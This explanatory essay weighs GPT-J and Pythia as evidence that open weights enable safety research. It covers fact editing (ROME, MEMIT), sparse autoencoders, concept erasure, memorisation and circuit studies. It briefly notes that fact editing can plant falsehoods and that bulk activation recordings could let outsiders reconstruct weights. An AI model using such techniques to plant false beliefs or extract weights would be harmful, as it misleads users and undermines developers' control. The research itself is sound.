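# EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia as evidence for the safety-research value of open weights

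## The models, the access they gave and the argument for releasing them

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues, and publishes them for anyone to download. It released GPT-J in June 2021 and Pythia, a suite of sixteen models, in 2023. Defenders of open models, including EleutherAI, cite both releases as evidence that open models allow safety research that is impossible with closed ones. Safety research broadly covers work on how AI systems fail or do harm and on how to prevent it. Much of the dispute is about interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, because outsiders cannot examine those workings if the model runs only on its developer's computers.

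Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server, which the group describes as a meeting place for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3, its new language model, but kept the model itself and let outsiders use it only through an online service. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that the volunteers were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and that they wanted a comparable model that the public could use and scrutinise. They had no budget for computing, but Google lent them its chips through a research programme. In January 2021 they announced a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, which asked for no money but expected them to publish the resulting weights (EleutherAI, 2021).

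EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023. It said it made the change because most contributors could not keep up their research on top of a forty-hour working week. By the time of the change, Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, an organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

### GPT-J

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of arithmetic operations and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The result depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The weights after the last step are the finished product,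 and anyone who has them and the code to run them can run the model.

GPT-J has 6,053,381,344 weights. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the model's documentation, reports that it was trained on 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps. Training took about five weeks, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*. The text came from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that EleutherAI had assembled and published because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 69.7%. The GPT-3 version closest to it in size scored 70.3%, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 76.2%. GPT-J was therefore a fair substitute for a mid-sized closed model of its day, though a poor one for the best. It could also run on a single graphics card, since it needs a little over 12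 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

GPT-J is a fully open model because EleutherAI published its weights, its training code and the Pile. The more common term, open-weight model, covers any model whose final weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as GPT-3, only through the developer's service.

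### Pythia

GPT-J's published weights show the result of training but very little about how the model changed along the way. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed Pythia so that researchers could study those changes. They chose consistency between models over the best performance from each, and trained eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, then 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They trained every size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, because earlier work suggested that models memorise less of their training text when it contains fewer repeats.

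Every training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens, and every model went through 143,000 steps:

143,000 × 2,097,152 = 299,892,736,000 tokens, or about 300 billion.

Each Pythia model was trained for a little less than one pass through the Pile or about one and a half passes through the deduplicated copy. The team saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at one point during training. They kept one before the first step, ten after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one after every thousandth step. Each model therefore has 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints, and the sixteen models together have 2,464.

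The team also fixed the data order, the sequence in which a model processes its training text. Within each of the two sets, all eight models received the same batch at the same step. If the 12-billion model can do something at step 80,000 that the 410-million model in the same set cannot, a difference in data cannot be the explanation. Biderman and colleagues trained the whole suite a second time after finding small inconsistencies between sizes in the first version, which brought the total to 544,280 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips.

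They found no existing suite that met the same conditions. The table follows their comparison, and each checkpoint count is for the model in that suite with the fewest checkpoints.

| Suite | Models | Checkpoints | What stood in a researcher's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 4, up to 1.5 billion parameters | 1 | No record of training before the final weights |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 4, sizes known only by estimate | 1 | Paid service only, with limits on permitted research |
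| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 6, up to 20 billion | 30 | Code, tokenizer and data order differ between models |
| OPT (Meta) | 9, up to 175 billion | 2 | Training data not public; most checkpoints unreleased |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 5, up to 176 billion | 8 | Data on application only; small undocumented differences in data order |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 8, up to 12 billion | 154 | |

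BLOOM, built by an international research collaboration, came closest in spirit. Its developers mostly kept to one data order, but when a training run became unstable, they rewound it and skipped the text that had caused the problem, without recording which text. EleutherAI's own earlier models, GPT-J and its successor GPT-NeoX-20B, differ not only in size but also in training code, how they split text into tokens and how much text they processed, so researchers can't attribute a difference in their behaviour to size alone.

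Pythia is also limited because it has only one training run per size and dataset. The random starting weights affect the results of every run, so a researcher with a single run cannot tell whether a pattern is general or due to chance. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 repeats would cost about 10 million dollars and decided against them. EleutherAI later retrained small versions from several random starts and released them as *PolyPythias*.

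### What each kind of access allows

"Access to a model" can mean at least five things, and each allows questions that the one before it leaves out of reach.

Someone who can only query a service can study the model's behaviour, such as how often it states falsehoods or whether its answers change when a name in the prompt changes from male to female. Many safety evaluations need nothing else, but the developer sets the terms of access. OpenAI charged for GPT-3, and Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, ran only part of their planned comparison with it because they could not afford the rest. The models behind the service also differed slightly from those in OpenAI's paper.

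A researcher who has the final weights can record the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a sentence, overwrite some of them and watch how the output changes. Researchers can use this to investigate where in the network a fact is stored, or whether the model internally represents something that its answer leaves out. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new text, to find out, for example, how easily a safeguard can be removed. Since a downloaded file stays the same, others can repeat the experiment years later.

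Releasing the training data along with the weights lets researchers trace a model's behaviour to its source and find out whether it worked out an answer or was trained on it many times. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J does better on sums whose numbers occur more often in the Pile. Black and colleagues expected the same of GPT-3 and Meta's FairSeq models but could not check, even though the FairSeq weights were public, because the developers had not released the training data.

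With Pythia's checkpoints and data order, a researcher can find the stretch of training in which an ability or a bias appears and then read the text the model had processed up to that point. EleutherAI's code repository for the suite, *pythia*, includes a tool for extracting the contents of every batch. Such a study still yields only a correlation between text and behaviour.

To establish a cause, researchers have to resume training from a checkpoint with altered text and compare the result with the original model, as Biderman and colleagues did with gendered pronouns. The weights alone are not enough for this, because the training program also keeps a running record of recent adjustments, called the optimizer state, which it uses to determine the next one. Without that record, the resumed run departs from the original for reasons unrelated to the altered text. In 2023 EleutherAI did not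 host the optimizer states for general download, citing their size and the low demand it expected, and asked researchers to request them by e-mail. It later made them downloadable for the 1-billion-parameter model in *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*.

GPT-J and Pythia provide evidence about different kinds of openness. Most developers of open-weight models publish only the final weights, so researchers cannot trace an answer to the training text or rerun part of the training. Studies that use only GPT-J's weights bear directly on the value of such a release. Results that depend on Pythia's checkpoints and data order support releasing much more than the final weights.

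### The argument of 2021

EleutherAI explained its policy in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which was online by mid-June 2021, when GPT-J was days old. InfoQ names Leahy as the author. The post has three numbered points, but the reasoning is easier to test as four premises:

1. Some safety research needs a model's weights.
2. Developers of closed models deny those weights to outsiders.
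3. Findings on the models available now bear on later, more dangerous ones.
4. Releasing the weights adds little harm.

If all four hold, releasing a model like GPT-J does more good than harm, and EleutherAI declared itself "quite certain" of that conclusion.

EleutherAI's main example of research that needs weights was interpretability. It also argued that some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models, so a researcher with little money cannot study them by training a small model. A year later, Black and colleagues wrote that the benefits of release were "not hypothetical" and listed seven works that earlier public releases had made possible.

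The claim about closed models was true of GPT-3 in 2021, when nobody outside OpenAI could download it. EleutherAI also distrusted the companies' motives, writing in its first-year retrospective that for-profit developers have incentives to play down risks and discourage probing. The post does not discuss what is now called structured access, in which approved outsiders can study a model without its weights becoming public. If this worked well, researchers' need for weights would no longer be a reason to publish them.

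The case for applying research on present models to future ones rests on a conjecture. EleutherAI took "extremely seriously" the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer, the same kind of network as GPT-3, with no radically new idea in its design. It argued that models of GPT-3's scale were safe enough to study, since GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe, and that researchers had a chance to do the important work before more dangerous models arrived. Black and colleagues were more cautious, offering GPT-NeoX-20B as a platform for experiments whose results "might generalize". But if important abilities emerge only at larger scales, as EleutherAI argued, then the behaviours that make a future model dangerous may be missing from the models that are safe to release, a difficulty neither text resolves.

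EleutherAI mostly argued that release adds little harm. It wrote that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that the method was simple and that it worked. Well-funded groups, including Microsoft, Google and several laboratories in China and South Korea, were already using it. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and that nobody could stop them from getting their own model. It compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had tried to ban even though people misused it.

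These percentages are guesses, and EleutherAI offered no calculation for them. The argument also works much better for states and large companies than for a harasser or a spammer, who could never have trained a model but can easily download one. Black and colleagues defended their later release by arguing that it would mainly benefit people with less funding and infrastructure. That is a good reason to expect both more research and more petty misuse from a release. The dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing tools already pose.

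Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responded within days in *Import AI 253* (Clark, 2021). He did not accept all of EleutherAI's arguments but was glad it had explained its reasons, and he said that Google, which had supplied the computing power, had given none.

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of "truly unprecedented" size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. Black and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that their case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances". Both statements follow from the premise about harm, which EleutherAI had defended by pointing out that GPT-3 already existed and had done nothing terrible. That defence does not cover a model beyond anything yet built. But a quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI gave no rule for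 the models in between.

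## Research that used the final weights, and whether it needed them to be public

EleutherAI's first two premises were that some safety research needs a model's weights and that developers of closed models keep those weights from outsiders. Studies of GPT-J and Pythia support both premises, but they are weaker evidence that the weights have to be public, because a developer's own staff, or outsiders it approves, could run the same experiments.

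### Changing a fact in GPT-J

If a prompt reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", a capable language model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find out which part of the network supplies that answer. Their method, causal tracing, uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. It takes three runs:

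1. Clean run: the researchers give the model the prompt and record its activations.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run, overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run, and let the model compute the rest.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the fact. The researchers measured the recovery as

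indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose weights OpenAI had published. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At that position, restoring the feed-forward parts brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

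To test whether those feed-forward parts store facts, Meng and colleagues changed one. They treated its second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k (the key) stands for the subject, and the product Wk (the value) stands for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first averaged the key for "Space Needle" over 50 short random contexts, which gave k\*. They then searched for a value, v\*, that made the model answer "Paris" but barely changed how it continued "Space Needle is a". Finally they replaced W with

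W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. C summarises which keys usually occur together, estimated from Wikipedia text. It is meant to keep the change from disturbing other facts. The team called the method ROME, for rank-one model editing.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method, ROME, on GPT-J with 2,000 false statements. After an edit, the model rated the false answer above the true one for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it still preferred the true answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model every false statement, but the change spread to similar subjects, for which it then preferred the true answer only 10.3% of the time.

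ROME changes one fact at a time, and on GPT-J its results deteriorated somewhere between ten and 32 edits. In a sequel, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, traced 501 facts in GPT-J itself and spread each change over layers 3 to 8. Their method, MEMIT, solves for all the new facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Δ is the change to one layer's matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, R is the difference between the desired values and those the old weights produce, and C₀ represents the facts already stored. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J scored 85.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of success, paraphrasing and specificity, compared with 50.3 when it was edited with ROME. The GPT-J experiments fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics card.

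The researchers could not have done this through a service that returns only text, because they had to record and overwrite activations and alter the weights. Whether it counts as safety research is more debatable, but an AI-alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported both papers, and a reliable way to correct what a model has stored would clearly be useful. It could also be used to plant falsehoods, as both teams warned and others later showed with GPT-J.

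### The check on the same model

Meng and colleagues found that their edits generalised best in roughly the layers that tracing had picked out, and took this as evidence that tracing had found where facts are stored. That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the pattern also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, each should be easiest to change in its own layer.

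"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and edited each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, where the ROME editing method is usually applied in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer but the last, although tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that people normally edit.

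Hase and colleagues then looked for a connection between tracing and editing success in other ways. They erased facts instead of replacing them, strengthened them, and used prompts with the same noise as in tracing, with four editing methods in all. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. They concluded that tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where best to change the fact. They still credited tracing with correctly identifying the last token of the subject's name as the place to edit.

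This matters for safety because researchers often support an explanation of a model by changing the part they think is responsible for a behaviour and checking that the behaviour changes. With ROME, editing almost any layer would have produced that change. Someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model would therefore be wrong to assume that tracing shows which layer to edit, or that a successful edit proves the explanation right.

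Hase and colleagues used the same model, collection of facts and editing method, so a difference between models could not explain their different conclusion. They also needed no permission to use the model. Peter Hase did the work as a student researcher at Google and used GPT-J even though Google had much larger language models of its own.

Hase and colleagues did not need GPT-J for their main point, though. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had released earlier, and reached the same conclusion. GPT-J let them test a model four times the size, but they were still unsure whether their result holds for models larger than GPT-J.

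In the longer term, GPT-J has been valuable as a common test bed. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) still used it with the original MEMIT settings, more than three years after its release. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) repeated the ROME experiments on Mamba, a different kind of network, and used a Pythia model of the same size for comparison. All these experiments needed only the final weights.

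### Features in Pythia and in Claude

Fact editing changes a model without explaining most of what its activations mean. A single neuron's activation is often hard to interpret because the neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations, called a direction.

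A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs on activations from Pythia's 70-million and 410-million-parameter models. For a list of activations x, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

Each row of the matrix M is a direction, or feature, and c says how strongly each feature is present. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, b is a set of learned offsets, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training minimises the loss

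L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and penalizing it pushes most of them to zero, so only a few features account for any one token. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card. To score a feature, the team had GPT-4 describe it from passages where it was active, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict its strength on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In the early layers, the features scored well above individual dimensions of the activations and older statistical methods, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Some features were very specific. Removing one that was active on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict a following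 "s".

The features also left out much of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. An autoencoder that loses this much information cannot support a claim that a model has no dangerous feature.

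Anthropic published very similar work a few weeks later without using Pythia. Bricken and colleagues trained their own model, which had one layer and 512 neurons, and trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, at least 160 times as many as the Pythia study used. They credited Cunningham's team with reaching the approach independently. So developing the method did not require public weights, although Anthropic trained its model on the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset. Pythia let a small group with little computing power develop the method at about the same time.

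Only Anthropic could take the next step, which was to apply sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it had been selling since March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported the results that May in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest autoencoder had 33,554,432 features, 65% of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. The team found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, deception and flattery, but warned that a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

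A 70-million-parameter model seems unlikely to have yielded most of these. A method first tried on tiny models worked on a commercial one, which is good evidence for EleutherAI's third premise, that findings on available models are relevant to more capable ones. Pythia may also have helped less directly, since Hoagy Cunningham, who led the Pythia study, co-wrote the Claude paper.

Outsiders used Pythia to find a problem with how researchers score features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, then replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features should score much worse, but in many settings the scores were similar.

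The features themselves differed. In the trained models, features in later layers became less tied to particular tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. In 2023, Anthropic had compared its one-layer model with a version that had random weights and found a clear difference in scores. Heap's team also found a clearer difference in the smallest Pythia model, but it narrowed in larger ones. That makes the check more relevant to larger models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, but nobody outside Anthropic can run it on that model.

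EleutherAI researchers also helped develop a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can detect a category in the activations if the average activation is the same for every category, and derived the smallest change that makes the averages equal. They used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of Pythia and of Meta's LLaMA models. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, prediction error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63. But guessing from token frequencies alone would have given 2.66, so the erasure probably damaged more than the model's handling of grammar. The proof also doesn't rule out recovering the concept with a non-linear method. LEACE is still used, for instance as the main erasure method in *Erasing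 the Wrong Thing* (2026).

### Whether the weights had to be public

The work on Claude is the best argument against EleutherAI's position. Anthropic's researchers studied the model that customers were using, less than three months after its release, on a scale no volunteer group could have paid for. Developers trying to make the most capable models safe can study them directly, while outsiders have to hope that results from smaller models carry over.

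The usual reply is that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. A developer chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Templeton and colleagues, for example, wrote that they had withheld the model's size and the units on some plots because Claude was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Readers can browse the features that Anthropic published, but cannot run their own text through the autoencoder or train another one to see whether the same features reappear.

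The record of GPT-J and Pythia supports part of this reply. Hase's and Heap's teams each corrected a widely used method, which they could do because they had the weights. Neither case involved a company hiding bad news, since the fact-editing papers came from universities and Anthropic had published its own comparison with random weights. The cases show that good researchers sometimes draw conclusions that are too strong, and that it helps if strangers can easily check them.

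Structured access could in principle provide the same check. A developer could let approved outsiders record and overwrite activations and change weights on its own computers, but take away only their results.

A developer would need to limit bulk recording of activations, because the recordings can be used to reconstruct the weights. ROME treats a weight matrix as multiplying keys to produce values, so anyone who collects enough keys and their values can solve for the matrix. Each of GPT-J's keys has 16,384 numbers, so about eight passages of 2,048 tokens would, in principle, be enough for one matrix. A developer could avoid this by having researchers train their autoencoders on its machines, but it would have to supervise them much more closely.

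Giving the weights only to approved researchers is simpler, but leaks are hard to prevent. Meta tried this with LLaMA in early 2023, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week.

Replication is harder to arrange than access. A second team would also need the developer's approval, possibly for work that might show the first team or the developer was wrong, and the developer would have to keep the old model available for years. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet from its own service in July 2025, so customers of that service can no longer even query the model whose features the 2024 paper describes. Anyone can still download GPT-J. If a developer promised long-term access and gave up any veto over publication, that would answer much of EleutherAI's case. Without such a promise, structured access mostly helps the researchers the developer has chosen.

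In practice, outsiders still get much less access than these experiments require. In 2025 and 2026, customers of closed models could get text and, in some cases, see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens or fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Selected evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, could test some models before release or with safeguards removed. This access is valuable for studying what a model does, but no major closed developer appears to offer outside researchers a general way to record or overwrite activations, so the second premise still holds for this kind of work.

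Outsiders can choose from many more open-weight models than in 2021, and these have replaced closed services for some tasks. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues relied on free credits from OpenAI to describe and score their features. They had to use GPT-3.5 for the scoring because OpenAI's public service did not return the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. Two years later, Heap and colleagues did both tasks with an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

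## Research that used the checkpoints and training data

In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues used three studies to show what its checkpoints and data order make possible. Pythia is also a good test of EleutherAI's third premise, that findings on current models bear on larger and more dangerous ones, because anyone can check whether the behavior of its small models predicts that of its large ones.

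### Retraining with different pronouns

Language models pick up stereotypes from their training text, but it is hard to tell which features of the text are responsible, because models trained on different datasets differ in too many ways at once. To test the effect of pronouns alone, Biderman and colleagues took the deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, and repeated the last 7% with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. The text and its order were otherwise unchanged. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%, in the same way.

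They then ran two tests of gender bias. In WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about two people with different occupations and must choose whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. An unbiased model picks the stereotyped pronoun half the time. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences.

Retraining reduced the share of stereotyped answers on WinoBias at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from giving mostly stereotyped answers to giving mostly anti-stereotyped ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which started with more bias. General performance, measured on LAMBADA, dropped only slightly.

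A researcher with only the final weights could fine-tune a model on the altered text, but that adds training instead of replacing part of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checkpoints and data order let researchers do something new, but weaker evidence about how to fix bias. The team replaced masculine pronouns instead of balancing masculine and feminine ones, which may be why the largest model overshot. CrowS-Pairs scores also moved erratically during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Bias scores varied widely between the repeated training runs of EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* too, and that team suspected the tests were the cause.

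### What the largest model memorises

A model that memorises its training text can reveal private information from that text. Biderman and colleagues wanted to know whether models memorise text better when it is processed late in training. If so, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it early in the training data.

They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They did this for every sequence in the order of training and counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If position makes no difference, those counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate:

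P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

P(k) is the probability that a batch contains k memorised sequences, and λ is the average number per batch.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model memorises an average of four sequences in each batch of 512. Then 1.8% of batches should contain no memorised sequences (e⁻⁴ = 0.018), 19.5% should contain exactly four, and 0.8% should contain ten or more. Now suppose the average is two in the first half of training and six in the second. The overall average is still four, but 6.9% of batches would contain none and 4.2% would contain ten or more. So if memorisation depended on a sequence's position in training, more batches would contain very few or very many memorised sequences than if the average were constant.

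The counts of memorised sequences for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted a Poisson distribution very closely, whether or not the training data was deduplicated. Placing sensitive text early or late in training would therefore not stop a model from memorising it. The researchers still suggested putting it at the start, so that developers could test a partly trained model and abandon the run if it had memorised the text.

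Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested that suggestion, along with the cheaper option of training a small model first. They treated each small or partly trained model as a forecast of what the finished 12-billion model would memorise, and scored it in two ways:

- Precision is the share of sequences memorised by the forecasting model that the finished model also memorised.
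- Recall is the share of sequences memorised by the finished model that the forecasting model had also memorised.

A developer worried about leaks needs high recall, because the finished model could reveal any sequence the forecast misses. The table gives some of the paper's results. Its compute figures use the paper's approximation that training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

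| Forecasting model | Cost relative to the finished 12-billion model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410 million, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4 billion, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12 billion, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 6.9 billion, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion, after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
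| 12 billion, after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The smallest model failed to memorise 803 of every 1,000 sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. The 6.9-billion-parameter model failed to memorise 205, though training it took more than half the compute used for the 12-billion-parameter model. Partly trained models did not predict any better what the finished model would memorise. Their recall, the share of its memorised sequences that they had also memorised, passed 0.9 only when 86% of the training was over. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the partly trained models, but Biderman and colleagues found an error in their analysis code and changed their conclusions.

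This is mixed evidence for EleutherAI's third premise. If a small model had memorised a passage, the large one almost always had too, but a small model's failure to memorise a passage was only weak evidence that the large one had not memorised it. The second case matters more for safety, since a developer usually wants to know that a dangerous behaviour will be absent. However, the result covers only one kind of behaviour in one family of models. The researchers repeated it on the deduplicated Pythia models but found no other suite on which they could check it.

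### When word frequency starts to matter

Razeghi and colleagues had found that GPT-J does better on arithmetic problems whose numbers are common in its training text, but researchers could not tell from its published weights when that pattern arose. Biderman and colleagues asked the Pythia models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" at several checkpoints. For each number that came first in a question, they compared average accuracy with how often the number had appeared in the training text up to that checkpoint. They did the same with trivia questions, counting the passages that mentioned all the important names in a question and its answer.

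The table shows the gap in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of first numbers and the least common tenth. Each prompt included four worked examples.

| Training step | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

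The researchers described a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show a correlation between frequency and accuracy. The change looks more gradual in their multiplication results, where the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was already about 30 points at step 39,000. The difference between model sizes is much clearer. Models below 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly, however common the numbers were, so someone who studied only those models would have missed the effect almost entirely.

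That supports EleutherAI's argument that researchers need access to large models, but it counts against relying on small ones. A high score on common problems can also be misleading, because the 12-billion-parameter model was far worse at the same kind of sum when the numbers were rare.

### Circuits across training and size

Small models are more informative about how a model performs a simple task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can account for its behaviour on a task. It consists of feed-forward layers and attention heads, the separate units in the attention part of each layer.

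One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, the researchers replaced the activations outside it with those from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the answer. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated the search at all 154 checkpoints for models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The other three tasks were choosing a pronoun, making a verb agree with its subject and completing a date with a later year.

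The finished models solve the names task in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the other name into the answer. The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes. Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The overall method stayed much the same through the rest of training, and the larger models used a similar one.

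If this holds more widely, researchers could use an explanation of a small model to study a large one, and the explanation could still apply after further training. A safety tool that monitored a particular head would be much less reliable, because that head's function might change.

Tigges and colleagues had chosen tasks that small models could manage, though, which made small and large models more likely to use the same method. They thought it "very possible" that harder tasks would show different trends. They also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit analysis because of the computing cost. Even on these tasks, circuits tended to grow with model size, and the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of attention head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name.

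A later study using the same checkpoints raised a problem with the dates. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined the unembedding matrix, or readout, which is the set of weights that turns a model's last activations into a score for every token. The score for token v is h · w, where h is the list of last activations and w is the row of the matrix for that token. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

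Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

A model can start giving the right answer because its activations contain new information (Δh), because the readout has changed (Δw), or for both reasons. The output alone does not show which of these happened.

Using activations from Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell singular from plural in prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512 of the model's training, the classifier was almost perfect, but the model itself still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. The team also trained small models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order. When they made only the readout learn faster, the gap between the classifier and the model closed sooner, with little effect on final performance.

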